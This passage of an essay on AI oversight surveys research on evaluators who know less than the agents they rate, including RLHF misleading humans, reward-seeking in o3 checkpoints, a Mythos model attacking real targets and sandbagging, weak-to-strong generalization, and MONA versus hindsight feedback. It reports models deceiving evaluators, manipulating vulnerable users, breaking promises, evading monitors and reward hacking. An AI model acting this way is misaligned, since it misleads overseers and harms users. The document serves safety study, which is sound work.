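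An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves in general would give ratings that were right on average, even without seeing any log. But that knowledge goes out of date when the agent's behavior changes. In the first case, an evaluator who knows that the agent always hides its failures will rate a silent log at −5, so the agent gains nothing by hiding them. If the agent then reports openly for long enough to win her trust, she will take a silent log to mean that it stopped early and rate it at 1, which is 5 points more than the agent would get for admitting a failure.

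Developers could instead give the training procedure a description of how the evaluator interprets what she sees. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first case above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the evaluator rates both the same even though she values them differently. Even with unlimited data and a perfect description of her beliefs, a reward function that strongly favours arranging to hide errors fits her ratings as well as the true one.

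### Evaluators with three to ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in people. They trained small, now long-outdated language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They rewarded answers according to a model of human judgments. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

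People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who evaluated answers had three minutes to decide which of two options was correct, using the passage and the model's argument. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Wen and colleagues compared the evaluators' verdicts with the known right answers.

| | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
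|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments on this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used all three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before.

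The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's tests despite passing 58% of the full set.

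A model that argues well for a wrong answer may not know that the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had detected deliberately sabotaged code in another model almost perfectly, and it did little better than chance on their own model. The probe may have missed what the model knew. But if neither the model nor its evaluators knew the answer was wrong, an overseer with all of the model's knowledge would have been fooled too. Training had found arguments that persuade people, much as it found the temperature tables in the earlier example.

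The size of the effect is doubtful. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the model that answered the questions was designed to read about 4,000, so it may often have been arguing about text outside its input. Reviewers who examined the paper's code, in a 2025 LessWrong post, attributed much of the result to bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. They fixed the bugs in one experiment and found no support for the original claim, though they didn't dispute that human feedback can reward misleading people. In the paper's favour, Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less.

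Williams, Carroll and colleagues found a related effect in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An overseer who checked a random sample of conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

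### Models that aim at the grader

The argument for matching knowledge assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects the overseer to rate highest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how far real models do this by testing whether a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its work, are changed. A model that tries to serve its users and a model that tries to satisfy its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers had to create conflicts between the two.

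They couldn't simply tell the model what the grader wanted, because models often recognise such statements as a test. Instead they trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, these described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

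gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does).

The gap is 1 if both copies follow the grader completely and −1 if both follow the users. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

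They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that didn't include safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the grader wasn't one of the parties, the gaps changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, examines several other explanations, including that later versions absorb the invented documents better, and finds that none accounts for the results.

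Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. With an early version of the model, the first copy broke the promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The late version had already broken the promise nearly 87% of the time before reading the documents.

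This partly supports the claim about matching knowledge. When the late version believed that honesty would earn a high rating, it usually kept its promise, as expected of an agent that seeks ratings. But if the grader can't detect a broken promise, or the model thinks nobody is grading, the ratings give it no reason to keep its promise. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that people used.

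Højmark and colleagues also collected signs of such behaviour in newer models. In one case from Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A grader who looked only at the solution would not have known this. Giving the grader the same knowledge as the model would remove this kind of hidden consequence.

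### A model that could say the attack was harmful

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. AISI had left the internet connected and switched off some of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted.

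AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues report that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) also told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, but the attack rate didn't fall.

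The model could name the harm when asked, so in one sense it foresaw the harm. But it may not have done so while planning the attack, when it often reasoned that the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic noticed that Claude similarly tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and listed it alongside recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

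These two failings are hard to tell apart from the outside. The model may have believed what AISI told it and attacked anyway. Or it may have disbelieved it, since a test can include false statements and a model pursuing a task has an incentive to doubt whatever stands in the way. Either way, giving the model the missing fact wasn't enough to stop it. Much of the discussion of extracting a model's knowledge assumes that the knowledge found will match what the model acts on, and here it often didn't.

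The result is more encouraging for an overseer who can veto actions. She could describe the proposed action to a separate copy of the model, ask whether it would hurt anyone, and refuse permission if the answer was yes. This would have worked in many of these cases, without tools for reading the model's internal activity. Relying on the reasoning the model wrote while attacking would work less well, because the model often wrote that no real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder, and report similar results for models from other developers.

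No overseer was rating each step before the model took it, so the incident doesn't refute the claim about safe incentives. It does show how much the claim depends on training. Good ratings can teach a model to avoid harms it predicts, but that training may not generalize to situations where the model's own reasoning has led it to stop predicting them.

### Judges of research proposals

An overseer can also have all the relevant information and still judge it poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

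With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The experts may also be wrong about some proposals, since nobody has carried them all out. Still, the test provides no evidence that models that are better at doing research are also better at judging research proposals. Developers who hope to use AI overseers for safety research would be relying on their ability to judge proposals.

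Labels that are right only 60% of the time can still be useful. If 101 judges were each right that often and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. A model trained on many unreliable labels can benefit similarly by learning the pattern in them and ignoring the noise.

### Students that outdo their supervisors

This possibility is the best evidence that an overseer may need less than matching knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model as a stand-in for a human overseer and a large one as a stand-in for a future AI system. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the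 student closed:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the same student with correct answers 80%, the share is 12/20, or 60%.

The stronger models usually did better than the weaker models that supervised them. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. This required training that also encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to rating an agent's actions. Simple training on the supervisor's labels recovered only about 10% of the gap there.

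The large model could do this because it had already learned most of what it needed from its earlier training, so the labels only had to indicate which part of that knowledge the task called for. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved a version of this for predicting numbers. Under certain assumptions, chiefly that the student can represent the truth, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the amount by which the two disagree, so a student that reproduces every label does no better than the supervisor.

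So it matters whether the student can learn the overseer's mistakes. Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 possible well sites as safe or unsafe and gets 200 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't find a rule that reproduces them, and it may learn to recognise safe ground better than she does. If she instead wrongly approved 200 sites downhill from old tanneries because she didn't know that tanneries pollute the soil, the student can easily learn that such sites get approval. Her labels are equally accurate in both cases, but only the random mistakes meet the condition Christiano proposed, that the agent should be unable to predict the errors in its reward. This condition is weaker than requiring the overseer to know as much as the agent.

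The evaluators' mistakes in the other experiments were consistent enough for a model to learn. A silent log always got the same mistaken rating, and people reliably trusted programs that passed a few simple tests. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it steers the agent towards actions the overseer overrates. Burns and colleagues cautioned that future models might imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors.

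Later work supports both the promise and the worry. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found in 2025 that students gained more when their knowledge differed more from their supervisors', which is another reason to avoid overseers that share the agent's blind spots. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), Yang, Shen and colleagues gave the student a second goal that conflicted with the supervisor's. The student tended to behave well on matters the supervisor knew about and badly on some the supervisor didn't, and this got worse as the difference in ability between them grew.

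In 2026, Anthropic reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* that it had set a team of Claude agents to find better ways for small models to supervise larger ones. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the small and larger models, and the agents recovered 97% on the same problem. But the agents' best method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The researchers also disqualified some entries in which the agents had gamed the test. They could do so because they had the correct answers, which an overseer of a more capable system would not have.

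## Judging actions by predicted results or by observed results

An overseer who doesn't know how good an action is can sometimes find out by waiting. The grid engineer can rate a switching plan before it runs, based on the results she expects, or let it run and rate it on whether the lights stayed on. Approval is foresight feedback, a rating the overseer gives before seeing the results. She gives hindsight feedback after seeing the results or a simulation of them.

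An engineer who rates an action by its observed results can see whether the lights stayed on without having to predict it, so she seems not to need to know as much as the agent. But she sees only what her instruments show by the time she gives the rating. Training on such ratings favours anything that makes the readings look good by then, including methods that nobody has thought of.

### What training on results can find

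In 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Top players took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human overseer could not have predicted how much the move would help. If AlphaGo's developers had rated each move on its apparent merits, they would have taught the program not to play this one. They rewarded it for winning instead, so it could learn to play such moves without anyone understanding them.

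Judging a move by its result works in Go because the rules determine who has won. Most rewards are less exact. In 2016, OpenAI described an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game. The developers had assumed that a high score would require finishing the race, but the agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong. When a more capable agent gets a good result by a method that nobody understands, it may have found a good strategy that people had missed, as AlphaGo did with move 37, or it may have exploited a flaw in the reward, as the boat-racing agent did. An overseer can't tell which from the result alone.

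The boat was reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps that earn the high reward only in combination. Suppose an agent disconnects a temperature sensor on Monday, which gains it nothing, and runs a transformer dangerously hot on Tuesday. Without the sensor, Tuesday's results look excellent. An overseer who rates the agent on those results rewards both steps, even if she never learns they were connected.

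### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, and their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step hacks that the overseer can't detect. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state sᵢ learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(sᵢ, a) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ],

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all later steps j, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A myopic agent maximises only r(sᵢ, a), the reward for the current step. That removes any benefit from setting up a later hack, but it also removes any benefit from useful preparation. MONA therefore adds the overseer's approval and has the agent maximise

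rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

Suppose running the transformer safely on Tuesday earns 5 points, and running it hot with the sensor disconnected earns 9. The overseer sees no good reason to disconnect the sensor on Monday, so she rates doing so at −1 and leaving it alone at 0. An ordinary agent (with γ at 1) compares a total of 8 for disconnecting the sensor with 5 for leaving it alone, and disconnects it. A MONA agent compares only −1 with 0, and leaves the sensor alone. The overseer only had to see no merit in disconnecting the sensor, and didn't have to guess what the agent might do on Tuesday.

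In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain this as a change in where the agent's foresight comes from. An ordinary agent gets most of it from the training procedure, which passes credit for later successes back to the actions that led to them. A MONA agent gets it from an overseer who judges in advance whether an action will be useful. The agent can still carry out long plans, and it can invent a new plan and explain it, but training rewards the steps only if they make sense to the overseer.

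Theorem 3.1 in the paper states how the incentives differ, using a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from one quantity to another wherever the first directly affects the second. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to something it is trying to maximise. In ordinary training, the action affects the current state, which affects the next state and so on, and every state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent choosing action aᵢ has an incentive to control only the current state sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval. It is not maximising later rewards at that moment, so no path through later states leads to anything it is maximising.

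The theorem does not rule out an incentive for the agent to control the approval itself, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. The proof also requires that approval not depend on what actually happens later. If it did, arrows would run from later states to the approval, and the agent would again have a reason to control those states.

MONA doesn't require the overseer to match the agent's knowledge. When only the agent knew that drilling site 7 was contaminated, the overseer's ratings gave it no reason to avoid or prefer the site. MONA is meant to be similarly neutral towards plans that the overseer doesn't understand, whereas ordinary training on results rewards a harmful plan whenever its measured results look good.

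### Three experiments

The first two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a long-outdated Google language model. In one, the agent turned a programming problem into ten test cases, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

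In one of the problems, the agent writes tests and then a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. If it writes ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "true" will pass them all. The agent given ordinary training learned to write tests like these. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on better tests that the researchers had held back. Both agents received the same scores at each step, and both tried easy tests during training. The only difference in their training was that, under MONA, the program's success gave the agent no credit for the tests it had written earlier, so only the ordinary agent could gain from making them easy.

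The setting was artificial because the model could already solve most of the problems. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They think this subtly affected how it learned.

In the second experiment, the agent read an invented loan application, rewrote it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while an agent that ignored nationality and relied on the applicant's cash flow could be right only about 70% of the time.

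The agent with ordinary training was right nearly every time and received almost no penalties. It was evidently using nationality in a way that the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference.

The monitor may not have taught the agent to conceal what it was doing. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still didn't. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, an overseer can't count on seeing a model's real reasons just because she has never penalised it for stating them.

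The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can get both into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 30, the agent earns 0.9 points on the first and 1.7 on the second, so an agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera.

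Here the researchers could adjust how many steps ahead the agent optimised and how good the overseer's foresight was. They computed approval from an agent that did the task as intended, then added random noise. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised only one step ahead did the task properly, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon was long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to block the camera.

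This is encouraging for overseers who predict poorly. However, a real overseer wouldn't know which horizon that was and would need to find one without being able to recognise the hack. Real overseers also make consistent mistakes, which are more dangerous than random noise.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the original team's released data for agents that used neural networks. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and exact approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with ratings from two simple classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

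As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results came from single runs. The classifiers also had to learn what a hack looks like, and someone who can't detect a hack couldn't teach them that. So MONA works very well in this game when the overseer's foresight is exact, but it is still unclear how well it works with a realistic overseer's judgment.

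The original team tested a fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but always went back to bidding normally, with or without MONA, so the experiment was inconclusive.

### Where the protection ends

Farquhar and colleagues showed that a small change in how the overseer forms her approval can bring the hacking back. In the loan experiment, approval had come from a rater who judged how good each rewritten application looked. They replaced this with the quality of the loan decision that a separate, unchanging copy of the model made from the rewritten text. The agent still optimised only one step ahead, but it learned to rewrite applications so that the other model's decisions depended on nationality.

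A different model took the later step, so the agent couldn't have been coordinating with itself. It had learned what made the other model decide "correctly". This fits the theorem, since the approval now depended on later events. A short horizon is therefore not enough protection by itself. The ratings also have to come from someone who judges whether the plan makes sense without checking how it turned out.

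MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the agent could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The researchers had to anticipate this hack, and they discouraged it with a small penalty for long programs. Flattering a user in a single reply is also a one-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier for overseers to detect and less damaging than multi-step hacks, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation.

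How much harm an agent can do in one step depends on the size of the step. An agent can't do much with a single click, but a one-step hack could be a disaster if the step is "run the grid for a month". Developers should therefore use steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that can't do unacceptable damage. For an agent far more capable than people, such steps might be very short, and nobody knows how short.

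A MONA agent could also still carry out a multi-step hack. Each step might happen to look good to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired a goal of its own during training and take a step that commits it to pursuing that goal later. MONA ensures that the reward doesn't encourage such hacks, but, as with the claim about matching knowledge, removing an incentive doesn't determine the agent's goals.

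### Rating advice after simulating what follows

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that foresight feedback causes the problem, because an AI system can influence what an evaluator predicts. Someone who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is rating how well she expects things to go, and the chatbot can improve the rating by making her too optimistic. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates what the user would do next and the results, and shows this to the evaluator before she gives a rating.

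They define two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the user's state of mind afterwards, and let EU(s, z) be how well things turn out for her, on average, if the world is in state s and she acts on z. Then

foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over the user's beliefs about s,

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over the AI's world model's beliefs about s.

The world model is a program that predicts what happens. In both cases the user acts on what the chatbot told her, but the cases differ in whose beliefs determine the expected results.

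Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one at the best price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The chatbot persuades her that a certain television has a 95% chance of being 8K, while the world model puts the chance at 10%. The conversation has a foresight value of 0.9 and a hindsight value of −0.8. If the chatbot had told her that the television probably wasn't suitable, and she had bought nothing, both values would be 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards a false assurance that training on hindsight would penalise.

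Liang and colleagues tested this on small, now outdated Llama language models acting as shopping assistants. Each customer had a requirement and chose among three products with eight features each. Only the assistant could see the product details. A larger Llama model played the customer, gave the ratings and, in the main experiments, simulated the results. The researchers measured the customer's real benefit on the same scale as in the television example, with a lower score for paying more than necessary.

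A chatbot trained on immediate ratings with one common method received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit to customers was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. In one example, the chatbot falsely said that two of the products had 8K resolution. When the evaluator learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before giving a rating, the average rating was only 0.41, but the average benefit rose to 0.18. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses had similar results.

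They then recruited 200 people to use two of the chatbots, one per person. The participants asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Those who bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
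| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The participants' first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, so an overseer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, but these limits apply equally to both chatbots.

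The simulated results don't have to come from a source that knows more than the AI being trained. This finding bears most directly on whether the evaluator's knowledge must match the AI's. When the researchers used the small model they were training as its own world model, the average benefit was still 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated the results. The rating could therefore improve on the evaluator's own expectations by using only what the AI already knew.

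This works only if what the chatbot says can't affect the simulation. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's input, so that the sales talk can't influence its predictions. They rightly conclude that the AI then has no incentive to distort the world model's errors, but it can still benefit from errors that are already there. If the world model wrongly treats every television from one company as having 8K resolution, training will favour a chatbot that recommends that company's televisions. The chatbot may share this mistake, but if it knows better, it has a hidden consequence to exploit. So borrowed knowledge is enough only if the simulation uses everything the agent knows. This was easy in the shop, since the important facts were in a list of product features. It is much harder when nobody can tell what the model knows, as in Christiano and colleagues'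 vault example.

### Two ways to deceive an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues reply in their paper that RLHS addresses a single-step hack, telling users what they want to hear, whereas they are concerned with the multi-step hacks that hindsight feedback can cause. They cite the loan experiment, in which approval based on results brought the hacking back. For future systems that surpass people, they think it is safer to use foresight feedback and prevent single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better assistance.

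The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other, because they differed in what was easy to corrupt. In the shop, the chatbot could easily mislead the customer about a television but couldn't change its resolution, so seeing the result corrected the rating. In the loan experiment, a result counted as "good" if it matched the data, and using nationality helped the agent match the data. Seeing the result made the rating worse, because the designers cared about how the agent reached its decision and the result didn't show that.

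Both problems would have been solved if the overseer had known what the agent knew. An evaluator who knew that the television didn't have 8K resolution would have immediately given the false assurance a low rating. An overseer who knew that the rewritten application still conveyed the applicant's nationality would have given the application a low rating, even if the resulting decision matched the data. When the overseer lacks the agent's knowledge, the choice between judging by predicted results and judging by observed results depends on whether the agent can more easily corrupt her expectations or the results she sees.

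Hindsight also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that when an evaluator sees N steps of results, her comparison of two AI systems differs from the true comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total value can't exceed 10. Seeing 10 steps past the first leaves a possible error of 3.1, and seeing 50 leaves less than 0.05. The error shrinks this quickly mostly because the formula gives so little weight to distant steps. If γ is 0.99, the total can't exceed 100, and seeing 50 steps past the first leaves a possible error of about 60. A week of results therefore gives little reassurance to an evaluator who cares nearly as much about harm in forty years as about harm next week.

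An overseer can also combine prediction and observation. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of constructing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task after this action | Rejects plans that she couldn't carry out herself |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose merit she can't see |
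| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a high reward without saying that a hack will cause it |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality and sees the result | The agent can steer her into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer judges the result | Rewards almost any hack that works in the simulator |
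| The agent finishes the task in reality and the overseer uses the final reward | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be right in many cases, and used this kind of approval in their main language-model experiments. RLHS is closest to the fourth, because a simulated customer, rather than the chatbot, acts on the advice.

The third method can give an overseer an accurate forecast of measured success, but that doesn't substitute for knowledge that matches the agent's. Suppose she asks a prediction market how well a loan agent's rewritten application will do. Traders may notice that it conveys the applicant's nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and bet accordingly. The overseer then gives the application high approval based on the forecast, without knowing that it conveys nationality, which would have made her reject it.

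Farquhar and colleagues leave it to others to test this ordering in realistic settings. Heath's game was a start, but its classifiers cover only a small part of the range.

### The cost of approving only what the overseer understands

Wei Dai proposed that an overseer give low ratings to actions she doesn't understand, an approach close to the safest methods in the table. Christiano thought this would leave her behind her competitors. Wei Dai had hoped to make up the lost performance by strengthening the overseer later, but Christiano answered that she might never catch up. By the time she understood why one action worked, the agent would have found a more sophisticated one that worked for reasons she still couldn't follow. She would give that action a low rating too, so the agent would have no motive to use what it knew.

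Rewarding results as well is the obvious remedy, but it can reward an agent for hiding bad results. For example, if an overseer rewards an agent for protecting a network whenever no attack appears to have happened, the agent can do as well by hiding attacks as by stopping them. Christiano thought rewarding results would be unsafe unless the overseer also knew what the agent knew, so he wanted to solve informed oversight.

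In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training on the overseer's predictions would greatly hinder AI development for no clear gain in safety. To train AlphaGo this way, its developers would have had to understand the advantages of each move beforehand, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. People can judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacts, and a business idea after someone has tried it. Ngo accepted that some prediction is unavoidable for plans that take decades, but saw no reason to give up evidence that arrives sooner.

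Ngo also questioned whether short-sighted training makes any difference. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. One can always construct a reward for a far-sighted agent that leads to the same choices:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the overseer rates an action at 8, the best action after it at 10, and γ is 0.9. The constructed reward for the first action is 8 − 9 = −1. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted value of what follows, 0.9 × 10 = 9, and gets 8 again.

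This is correct, and it shows that the source of the ratings can matter more than the agent's horizon, which is consistent with what Farquhar and colleagues found when they based approval on results. But the constructed reward still comes from the overseer's predictions, so it doesn't show that rewarding actual results is equally safe. Ngo also noted that the two kinds of training are equivalent only if the agent can't interfere with the training process. If the agent can raise later ratings by tampering with them, only a far-sighted agent has a reason to prepare to do so. Ngo thought this unlikely to matter in practice, because an agent would rarely discover how to tamper by accident.

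Ngo objected that an overseer with enough foresight to train a competitive agent would be exposed to the manipulation that her foresight was supposed to prevent. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph before seeing the next. The agent plans a good novel that contains propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If she predicts it in enough detail, she in effect reads the propaganda, and it may sway her. If she can't, Ngo argued, she also can't judge other plans that depend on details, such as which bolts a rocket will need months later, so she can't train a competitive agent.

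This argument seems too strong. An engineer can approve an order for bolts because the design calls for them, without imagining every later stage of construction. In the programming experiment, the rater could see that a test was correct without predicting the program that would follow, and this was enough to train an agent that wrote better programs. But the tasks were short, and Ngo may be right about plans whose early steps make sense only in light of many later ones.

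Rohin Shah, a co-author of the MONA paper, answered Ngo in 2020 that small errors in approval are much less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small errors in a reward. A person rating the boat's actions wouldn't have approved of going round in circles. An overseer would also disapprove if an agent she had told to collect berries began taking over the world to get more. Shah agreed that short-sighted training probably wouldn't produce an agent that thinks in a short-sighted way. He also expected overseers to become more capable than the agents they train, through help from other AI systems. If they didn't, he thought approval might offer little advantage.

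They also discussed a compromise in which the overseer watches a sequence of actions and then rates each one separately. Ngo thought this would lessen the disadvantage of relying on predictions but leave more room for manipulation. If several actions together convince the overseer that the final result is wonderful, she will rate them all highly, just as ordinary training would. The later loan experiment supports this concern. Shah has since suggested a smaller concession for agents that operate computers, in which the overseer sees the immediate effect of each action but nothing after that. For example, an overseer who sees that a click opened the wrong page can then approve going back.

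An agent trained with foresight feedback can sometimes outperform its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, and may do better. For example, an agent trained on a Go master's chances of winning from each position could always pick the best available move, which the master sometimes overlooks. But it would probably not play move 37 if the master couldn't have won from the resulting position.

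Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems more capable than those of 2025, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They didn't recommend it for 2025 systems, since they thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm.

Whether an overseer should reject every plan it can't understand depends on how many of those plans are bad, and how bad they are. Suppose 19 in 20 are worth 10 and the rest are worth −100, like the drilling sites. An overseer who always chooses doing nothing over these plans then gives up an average of 4.5 points each time. If training on results has taught the agent to find plans that only look successful, perhaps one in five is bad. The average is then −12, and rejecting them all is better. The overseer can't learn the proportion of bad plans from the agent's record, because their results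 looked good too.

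## Whether debate can give the overseer what the agent knows

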